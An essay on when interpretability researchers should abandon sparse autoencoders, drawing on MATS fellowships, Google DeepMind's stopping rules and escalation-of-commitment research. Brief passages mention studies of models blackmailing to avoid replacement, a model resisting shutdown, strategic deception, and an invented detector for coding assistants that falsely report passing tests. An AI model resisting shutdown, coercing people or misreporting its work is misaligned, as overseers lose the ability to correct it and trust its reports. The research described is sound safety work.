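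Sixteen fellows worked on these eleven papers. That is a large number for a specialism in which, Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates, the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full time. Five of the fellows also have papers on the list that are not about SAEs, and at least three of the five published theirs after March 2025, when Google DeepMind's team reported its negative results. Two of these three had used SAEs to study how a model recognises familiar names, and later used linear probes to detect names, dates and citations that a model had made up. The third helped to test whether models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced.

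The list covers only papers that MATS associates with the cohort, so the other eleven may have changed direction too. It can show that some fellows moved on, but not what share did.

MATS deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability research in its next cohort, winter 2025. That cohort began in January, so the change cannot have been a response to the results that came out in March. MATS had about 80 places, but its 87 prospective mentors together wanted 223 fellows, so its choice of mentors strongly influenced what newcomers worked on. Of the first 28 papers on MATS's long list for that cohort, four are about SAEs or crosscoders (a related kind of dictionary that two models share), and all four report faults in them.

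In early December 2026, none of the 11 newest papers on MATS's research page was about SAEs. The page still features a 2023 SAE paper, led by a fellow, that helped start this line of work. MATS as a programme has clearly not stayed with SAEs, but each cohort is mostly new people, so this is weak evidence about whether the earlier fellows did.

Mentors can also change what many newcomers do at once. Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows, and he has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* page lists several 2025 papers with SAEs in their titles, but the first five it lists from a major 2026 conference do not mention SAEs. If a popular mentor backs the wrong method, dozens of people may learn it, but they may also hear early if he changes his mind.

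### A study that would settle it

No published study appears to have tested whether a fellowship makes people stay with a method. MATS could test this with its own records. It matches fellows to streams using rankings from both mentors and applicants, so when an SAE mentor and another mentor wanted the same applicant, the rest of the applicant pool must sometimes have determined which stream that person joined. Researchers could compare how many of these applicants from each stream were still publishing on SAEs three years later.

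The study would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% in one group and 40% in the other. At sixteen SAE fellows per cohort, reaching 95 would take six cohorts.

Even a clear difference could come from skill rather than sunk costs, because people trained on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better at using them. The study should also look at what people switch to. A lack of skill should hardly delay a move from SAEs to linear probes, which are easy to learn, but it should delay a move to AI policy. Someone unwilling to waste her work on SAEs would be slow to make either move.

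### Fellows who found faults

Kantamneni and Engels are the clearest example of newcomers publishing evidence against the method they were taught. They worked in Nanda's stream, and two of their co-authors, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, had helped make the Gemma Scope dictionaries tested in the paper. By their own account, SAEs kept looking promising until the two fellows tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. They were discouraged, because they had wanted SAEs to do better, but eventually decided that a rigorous negative result was still a contribution. Their paper was much more negative than a post they had published a few months earlier.

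Publishing a negative result does not seem to have hurt Kantamneni and colleagues. By spring 2026, MATS listed 75 citations for their paper, compared with 67 for BatchTopK, a popular SAE design that fellows from the previous cohort had published a few months earlier.

But the fellows' mentor already had doubts about the method, so their negative results did not put them in conflict with the person whose reference they needed. A harder test would be a fellow whose results embarrassed a mentor who still believed in the method, but if she quietly dropped the project, nobody outside the mentor's stream would know.

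Many other fellows have published faults in SAEs:

- Three fellows from summer 2024 and their colleagues trained small SAEs on the directions in a larger one. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so it was not a basic unit.
- Chanin, who was a fellow in the winter 2025 cohort, and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE mixes related concepts together if it allows too few latents to be active at once. They think most commonly used SAEs have this fault.
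- The paper that named feature absorption came out of LASR Labs, where the team's supervisor, Joseph Bloom, had created SAELens. ML Anthology's *Bloom, Joseph Isaac* page shows that a leading conference accepted it in 2025.

Fellows have also criticised one another's work. Two fellows from the summer 2024 cohort helped to introduce TPP, a measure that Chanin later advised against using. Outside SAE research, winter 2025 fellows helped to show that the usual model-editing methods fail to implant facts deeply, whereas training a model on invented documents that assume the fact often succeeds.

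Finding faults is therefore a respectable way to start a career in interpretability, but it may not get people out of a failing line of research. A specialist in the faults of SAEs still needs other researchers to care about SAEs, and her next paper will be easiest to write if it is also about them.

### Money that names a method

A funder can ask for work on a problem or for work with a particular method. In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety. One was finding how models represent features, the problem SAEs are meant to solve, but applicants could propose a rival method. Decode Research, by contrast, sought a grant to make dashboards specifically for SAEs. A mentor's stream can work like a narrow call for proposals, because it offers newcomers money and supervision if they use certain ideas.

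When a fellowship call names a method, reviewers can judge proposals more easily and groups can share tools. But if the method begins to fail, applicants still have a reason to include it in their plans. Funders could avoid this by naming the problem instead and asking for a comparison with the best simple method.

People sometimes defend funding a doubtful line of research by arguing that a programme is easier to stop than to start. This option-value argument assumes that someone will stop the programme when it should end. But people who earn their living from a method have a reason to argue for it, and if only specialists can judge the work, the funder has to ask those same people whether to keep paying them.

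This worry applies more to permanent jobs than to fellowships. MATS could cut interpretability's share of its programme without dismissing anyone, because every cohort ends after a few months. The programme's short length pushes fellows towards quick results, but it also lets the organisers change course easily. A 12-month extension removes some of that flexibility. Funders could restore it by letting fellows change method during the extension without reapplying.

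### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the trouble starts earlier, when people choose which problems to work on. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when nobody can check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field will be working on easy problems, whether or not they are important.

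In this story, Bob continues because he expects more results and more funding. He would do so even if he could forget everything he had spent, so he isn't honouring a sunk cost. Selection of this kind could therefore explain why a field stays with a method even if every researcher in it ignores sunk costs. The two explanations can be distinguished when the method stops producing results, because Bob should then leave, whereas someone honouring a sunk cost would stay.

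Wentworth also says that individuals flinch from hard problems and then find reasons for working on easier ones. He blames recruitment, which he thinks relies too much on student clubs that attract fairly ordinary science undergraduates. He would rather recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc and have them form a mostly separate community.

The selection argument is plausible, and MATS's structure fits it reasonably well. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* says that candidates advance based on a short sprint project, and that the typical scholar publishes at least one paper at a top conference. Both favour problems that yield results quickly. The claim about recruitment is weaker, because it rests on Wentworth's impressions of the people he has met. He also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, which his opponents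 deny.

Nanda defends nearly the opposite policy. He starts with what AI safety will need by the time AI reaches human level, then picks the parts researchers can study on today's models. He could point out that tractable problems are also the ones where researchers can find out they are wrong. The DeepMind team could measure how well SAEs detected harmful requests, whereas outsiders had no way to check MIRI's progress.

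Wentworth could reply that learning which method works better on tractable problems doesn't help if the important problems lie elsewhere. Nanda's policy works only if success on today's models is evidence about future ones. But Wentworth's alternative needs some way to tell a researcher making slow progress on a hard problem from one making none, and he offers little beyond the judgement of people who understand the problem. Nanda has the better case on the narrower question of when to drop a method. The two also agree more than it seems, since Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that interpretability was probably too popular compared with other safety research.

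### Skills that outlast a method

When a method falls out of use, a fellow's loss depends on what she learned while using it. Google DeepMind advises researchers to begin with prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and to design new methods only when these fail. People who test sparse autoencoders properly have to learn most of these simpler methods anyway, because they need them as baselines.

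In the same interview, Nanda described a case where the simplest tools were enough. A model working through maths problems had interfered with an attempt to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was merely confused about which instruction mattered more. When he told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, it stopped resisting. He didn't need an SAE, but a good SAE experiment requires the same skill of forming a rival explanation and changing one thing to test it.

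Some winter 2025 fellows kept studying the same problem as they changed methods. They first used crosscoders to study how further training changes a model. Later they found that simply subtracting the old model's activations from the new one's revealed a lot about narrow training. More recently, two of them helped develop a method that compares only the models' next-word predictions, and it identified what a model had been trained on better than existing methods did. A fellow who thinks of herself as studying this problem can change tools more easily than one who thinks of herself as a crosscoder specialist.

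Theoretical ideas can carry over too. Sharkey and two fellows from summer 2024 argued that a good SAE should give the shortest accurate description of a model's activations. His group now applies the same principle to a model's weights, though he is not yet confident that they have found the right type of description.

A fellow working on SAEs learns which released dictionary to trust, how to set the sparsity penalty and how to read a dashboard, and these skills are much less useful outside SAE research. Still, she can pick up most of them in a few months, and the pivot penalty should be small if she moves to a neighbouring method. Mentors could make such a move easier by having every fellow build the strongest simple baseline before she uses the method the stream is known for.

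## Signals and rules for abandoning an approach

A fellow who builds a strong baseline first may find that it outperforms her mentor's method. One such result is seldom reason enough to abandon the method, but it should change what she does next. She can repair the method, put less effort into it or stop. The table lists six warning signs and the response that usually makes sense for each.

| Signal | Why it matters | Typical false alarm | Usual response |
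|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated losses to simple baselines | The extra effort gains nothing | Testers picked the best of many baselines after seeing the scores | Repair once, then invest less |
| No better than a random control | The result does not depend on what the method learned | The measure is too crude to tell good from bad | Repair the measure; if the tie remains, drop the claim |
| Gains only on the method's own measures | Nobody knows what the gains are good for | The method is young and few people have tried to apply it | Invest less |
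| Claims that shrink after each failure | Fewer and fewer results could count against the method | Researchers have learned where it works | Invest less, unless the smaller claim passes a new test |
| No confirmed new prediction in a set period | Supporters only explain failures afterwards | They have made too few attempts | Invest less |
| A rival that explains the same failures | People lose little by leaving | Critics have not tested the rival as hard | Exit, for most people |

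Any one of the first five signals alone should not lead to abandoning an approach, because false alarms are common. If a sound method has a 10% chance of showing each of the six signals in any year, independently of the others, it has a 47% chance of showing at least one that year but only an 11% chance of showing two or more. Real signals are not fully independent, because one badly trained dictionary can produce several of them.

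Losing to the best of many baselines can be misleading. If a new method and five simple ones are equally good, the new one will come first only one time in six, and it will fail to come first in four such tests in a row 48% of the time. Testers can avoid most of this problem by choosing the strongest baseline on separate data before the final test. This objection doesn't apply to the SAE results from Kantamneni and colleagues, because their design favoured the new method.

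If a trained dictionary ties with a random one, researchers should test the measure on a dictionary they already know to be better, as Chanin did. They should replace the measure if it fails to identify the better dictionary. If it succeeds, the tie is real, and they should drop any claim that depended on the trained dictionary doing better than the random one.

Narrowing a claim improves it if its supporters can say in advance where the method will work and where it will fail. But the narrower claim is usually worth less than the original, even if it is true, so the group should lower its estimate of what it will gain by continuing.

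Lakatos refused to set a time limit for new predictions, so a group has to choose its own, and it should count attempts as well as months. Suppose one in four bold predictions from a sound method comes true. Three failures in a row would then happen 42% of the time and be weak evidence against the method, while eight in a row would happen only 10% of the time.

The last signal, the arrival of a better alternative, is the strongest because researchers usually stay with an approach for lack of one. SAEs do not yet have such a rival as a general account of what models represent. Parameter decomposition would explain some of their failures, but it is still unproven at scale. For detecting a concept that people can already name, a linear probe is a sufficient alternative.

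Of the possible responses to negative evidence, repairing the approach is the most open to abuse. Repair is reasonable when supporters can name the fault, predict how much fixing it will help, and limit the time and resources they spend on it.

### Google DeepMind's working rules

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the rules it now uses to avoid fooling itself. A project starts from a final goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as making future models believe that nobody is testing them. Researchers pair that goal with a proxy task. Success on a good proxy would make them think they were closer to the goal. The team's example is that a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now" could do very well on a poor proxy task and still miss strategic deception.

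Researchers then spend a few days on the simplest methods before trying anything elaborate. If they are exploring out of curiosity and have no proxy task yet, they set a time limit. Every few days they ask what the main idea is and whether they have found anything. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task on which their insights make a difference, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. The team aims for what Nanda calls an "aggressive two weeks" to find early evidence that the direction is promising, and drops it if there is none. Anyone who wants to continue without a proxy task should set a second time limit and extend the work at most once.

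Setting a limit on the first day is a sensible precaution against sunk costs, because the limit cannot depend on how much people go on to spend. The scheme's main weakness is that explorers may choose the proxy task after they have their results. If someone tries ten unrelated tasks, each with a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, she has about a 40% chance of at least one such success. She should therefore repeat the successful test on a new model or dataset before relying on the result.

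The obvious objection, which resembles Ngo's, is that deep work needs longer. Some economic theory supports this. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* (2017), a review of a US energy research agency, cites Manso's work on motivating researchers. Manso argues that strict rules for ending failed projects suit incremental improvements, while exploration needs tolerance for failure and long time horizons.

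The DeepMind team replied that the objection might be right and that its own members disagreed about how much weight to give it. They agreed that some of the field should do undirected work, but thought too many people already did because they enjoyed it. The team also said readers could treat the two weeks as a check-in. People may continue if they still have ideas or see progress, as long as they consciously decide to. They can also try another approach to the same problem, and fields with slower experiments should have longer limits.

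The point about trying another approach is the best part of this reply, because someone can spend ten years on a problem and still give each approach only a few weeks. But letting people continue whenever they still have ideas nearly abolishes the rule. Enthusiasts always have more ideas, so only signs of progress should count. The team also makes an exception for Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which mostly follows its curiosity and uses objective tasks as a final check. The team thinks that group's strengths justify looser rules, but doubts that most readers have the same strengths.

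The team says the rules have helped, but it does not compare its project with similar ones that had no such rules. Better evidence comes from psychology and from organisations that fund or manage risky projects.

### Experiments on stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies in advance a result that will end a project. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to make people respond to evidence about a losing course. Three worked best: setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the project missed them, making a bad outcome less threatening, and judging people on how they decided instead of on the results. In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix report that careful deliberation did not help. People who had to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option still escalated their commitment, and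 those held accountable for outcomes committed more.

FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and lists it as failed. That attempt tested accountability for process and for outcomes, so the entry records no replication of the result for minimum targets. Dunegan and colleagues also found no support in a working organisation for reducing the risk of project failure, a strategy similar to making bad outcomes less threatening.

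Who sets the target may matter. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), senior executives decided whether to keep a failing new product on the market. Those who had committed at launch to a rule of their own did little better than those with no help. A rule set for them in advance worked better, and having a new person decide worked slightly better still. No method removed the bias completely. Simonson and Staw's participants set their own minimum targets and apparently benefited, so the two studies conflict. Perhaps executives are better than those participants at writing rules that leave them room to continue.

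Boulding and colleagues also found that better information did little to reduce the bias. Pala and colleagues got a more hopeful result from students who had backed a failing supermarket strategy. After the bad news, students with no help invested €624,000 on average. Those who received a list of important factors invested €489,000, and those who received a diagram of how the factors affected one another invested €433,000. Only the difference between the diagram group and the group with no help was statistically significant.

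A stopping rule can make people more likely to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave MBA students a case about a new valve whose market share had slipped to 23.75%. Some of them had read that the share must reach at least 25%. Although the valve had missed this target, these students thought its performance less bad and the company's goal more attainable than students without a target did, and they were more likely to continue. This was true even of students who had not launched the valve themselves.

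Liang's explanation is that people treat the minimum as a goal in its own right and try harder when they are close to it. The experiment suggests that a group should agree in advance to count a near miss as a miss, and let someone else apply the rule. It tested only a near miss, so it doesn't show that minimum targets usually do harm.

### Projects in working organisations

Some evidence from real organisations supports having someone new decide whether a project continues. *Escalation of commitment in NPD and cost saving IT projects* describes a natural experiment on 820 projects over four and a half years, in which managers had to approve each project at a series of stages. Projects were more likely to pass a stage when the same manager had approved the previous one. This fits escalation, but managers who already know a project may also have good reasons for confidence that a newcomer lacks.

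Review gates alone are not enough to prevent escalation. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) examines how projects at the phone maker Sony Ericsson escalated despite a process meant to limit early commitment. At first, too little was known for anyone to show that a business case was wrong. Later, when better information was available, people were focused on finishing and did not update the case. When they did revise it downwards, the extra organisational attention seemed to make stopping less likely. An interpretability group could run into the first two problems if it tests a method on a real task only after months of building.

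ARPA-E, the energy agency in the National Academies review, is a closer match because it funds risky research. Its programme directors meet each project team every quarter and rate the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major milestones and may not recover. Directors can end, cut or extend a project.

In practice, directors seldom ended a project. Of 440 completed projects, only 25 had stopped early, although 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter. The average project gained half a year and $0.2 million. The National Academies defended the lack of a fixed rule, such as ending any project after two red quarters in a row, because a team might be in trouble for a temporary reason such as illness. The ratings give this some support, since 34% of red projects had improved by the next quarter. But directors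 also often changed the milestones, so some ratings may have improved because the targets became easier.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, found that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had cut or shortened were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size. Staff may have been identifying the weak projects, but cutting a project can also stop it from producing outputs. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive if the funder also accepts high risks at the start.

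ARPA-E also offers a rough test of whether new decision-makers are more likely to end projects, because its directors serve for about three years and 70% of projects changed director at least once. The National Academies reported that projects with a new director were no more likely to end early than the others. This is weak evidence against Boulding and colleagues' remedy, because few projects ended early and those that did had less time to change director.

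It is uncertain whether ARPA-E's approach produces better results. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* describes a study in which start-ups funded by the agency patented more than comparable firms but were no more likely to succeed. An agency spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research sponsored by ARPA-E. Equal success could still be a respectable result if the agency had chosen riskier projects.

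The drug company AstraZeneca reports a much larger improvement. It reviewed its drug projects from 2005 to 2010 to find out why so many had failed, then began to judge projects on whether they had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The company also tried to reward "truth seeking". The share of its candidate drugs that got through the last main stage of clinical trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* gives an industry average of 6%.

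This before-and-after comparison can't show that better stopping decisions caused the rise. *Six decades of evidence* (2026) points out that AstraZeneca also changed how it validated targets, modelled doses, selected patients and assessed safety. A company that overhauls its research after an unusually bad period might have improved somewhat anyway. The figures are also a poor guide to work on new biology because, as BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes, they cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug.

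An industry-wide recovery is a less likely explanation. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* found that the overall success rate fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then began to rise. The paper measures success differently from AstraZeneca, but the trend it found is nothing like an almost fivefold increase. According to the paper, recent success rates can also look too high because some trials that will fail have not finished.

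A company can raise its success rate without producing more drugs. If it takes 100 candidates into trials and 4% succeed, it gets four drugs. If it becomes much stricter and takes only 21, a 19% success rate still gives it four. That would save a lot of money, but the company might have rejected some good drugs.

Interpretability groups could copy AstraZeneca's review more easily than they could reproduce its results. *Six decades of evidence* reports that the original review found safety issues accounted for more than half of the terminated projects, a pattern that is hard to see when looking at one project at a time. A laboratory could go through all its SAE projects from the past two years, including unpublished ones, and record why each succeeded or failed.

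### An invented project over six months

Suppose two researchers have six months to build a detector for cases where a coding assistant reports success despite knowing that its code has failed a test. Their final goal is to catch future models that hide failures. Their proxy task is to rank 600 reports by a current model, half of them false. They hope to use an SAE's dictionary, and their simple alternatives are a linear probe and a second language model that reads the transcripts.

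Before starting, the team writes down the tests for the first two months and for the end of the project. They will accept a dictionary that scores up to 0.03 AUROC below the better alternative, because its latents may help explain why a report is false. With this many reports, chance would produce a gap that large between equally good detectors roughly one time in twenty. Their research lead sets the thresholds, a colleague from another project applies them, and a near miss counts as a miss. The team may repair the dictionary once and extend the work on it once, but they must write down the extension's test before it begins.

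| When | Written down in advance | Invented result | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | Up to 20 latents together score at least 0.70, or the dictionary goes | 0.74 | Continue |
| End of month 1 | The dictionary comes within 0.03 of the better simple method, or gets one month of repair | Dictionary 0.78, probe 0.86 | Repair, by training the dictionary further on code |
| End of month 2 | The repaired dictionary reaches 0.83, or the team stops using it as a detector | 0.82 | Less investment: one researcher moves to the probe |
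| End of month 4 | The dictionary leads to more confirmed causes of false reports than either alternative, or the team drops it | Dictionary 2, random dictionary 2, reading transcripts 3 | Exit from the dictionary |
| End of month 6 | On 600 new reports from another model, the probe beats the language model by at least 0.03, or work on it ends too | Probe 0.84, language model 0.79 | Continue with the probe |

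The rule is hardest to follow in the second month, when the dictionary has improved by 0.04 and missed its target by only 0.01, well within the margin of error. The researchers could fairly say that the repair helped, but they agreed to decide only whether the detector was worth another month, and the probe is already better and easier to use.

One researcher then uses the extension to test the smaller claim that the dictionary can help people find causes nobody had thought of. Three colleagues each get 40 hours to look for causes. One uses the trained dictionary, one uses a dictionary with random directions, and one only reads transcripts. A suggested cause counts only if changing it in the prompt changes how often the assistant makes false reports. One colleague per method is far too few to show that dictionaries are useless for discovery. But the team needs a positive reason to spend two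 more months on this dictionary, and the test doesn't provide one. If the colleague using the trained dictionary had found five causes that the other two missed, one researcher would have continued using it for discovery.

In all, the dictionary takes six of the twelve person-months. None of the decisions depends on how much the team has already spent on it. The last test holds the probe to the same standard, because otherwise the team might become attached to its new method.

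### Researchers, teams, funders and fields

The same result can give one researcher good reason to leave an approach and another good reason to stay, because they differ in their prospects and in what they would lose by switching. A fellow with a nearly finished paper on dictionaries may sensibly stay while a newcomer should start with something else, without either of them deciding whether the method has a future.

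A team can decide separately for each use of a method whether to abandon it. For example, it might stop using dictionaries as detectors, keep its existing ones for exploring odd behaviour, and let one member try to improve them. It can also arrange an outside check, which a researcher working alone may lack. The person who introduced the method should explain the results but should not have the final say on whether they are good enough.

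A funder sees many teams at once and can do things they cannot, such as paying for a rival's tools or asking several groups to run the same baseline. It should be careful about ending every project that shows the same signal, especially if the groups used the same dictionaries. If every funder decides that a method deserves only a little of the field's effort and assumes that another will support it, the method gets no funding.

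Nobody decides for a whole field when to abandon an approach, and the best outcome may be one that no simple rule would produce. In Kitcher's model, three of twenty researchers should stay with a method whose prospects have fallen well below its rival's. If all twenty apply the same sensible rule to the same evidence, all will leave. A funder could prevent this by openly paying a few to stay, preferably those who will train new dictionaries or try different tasks, so that their work produces new evidence. In return, the funder could ask them to state what result would justify bringing others back, such as repeated success in blind audits.
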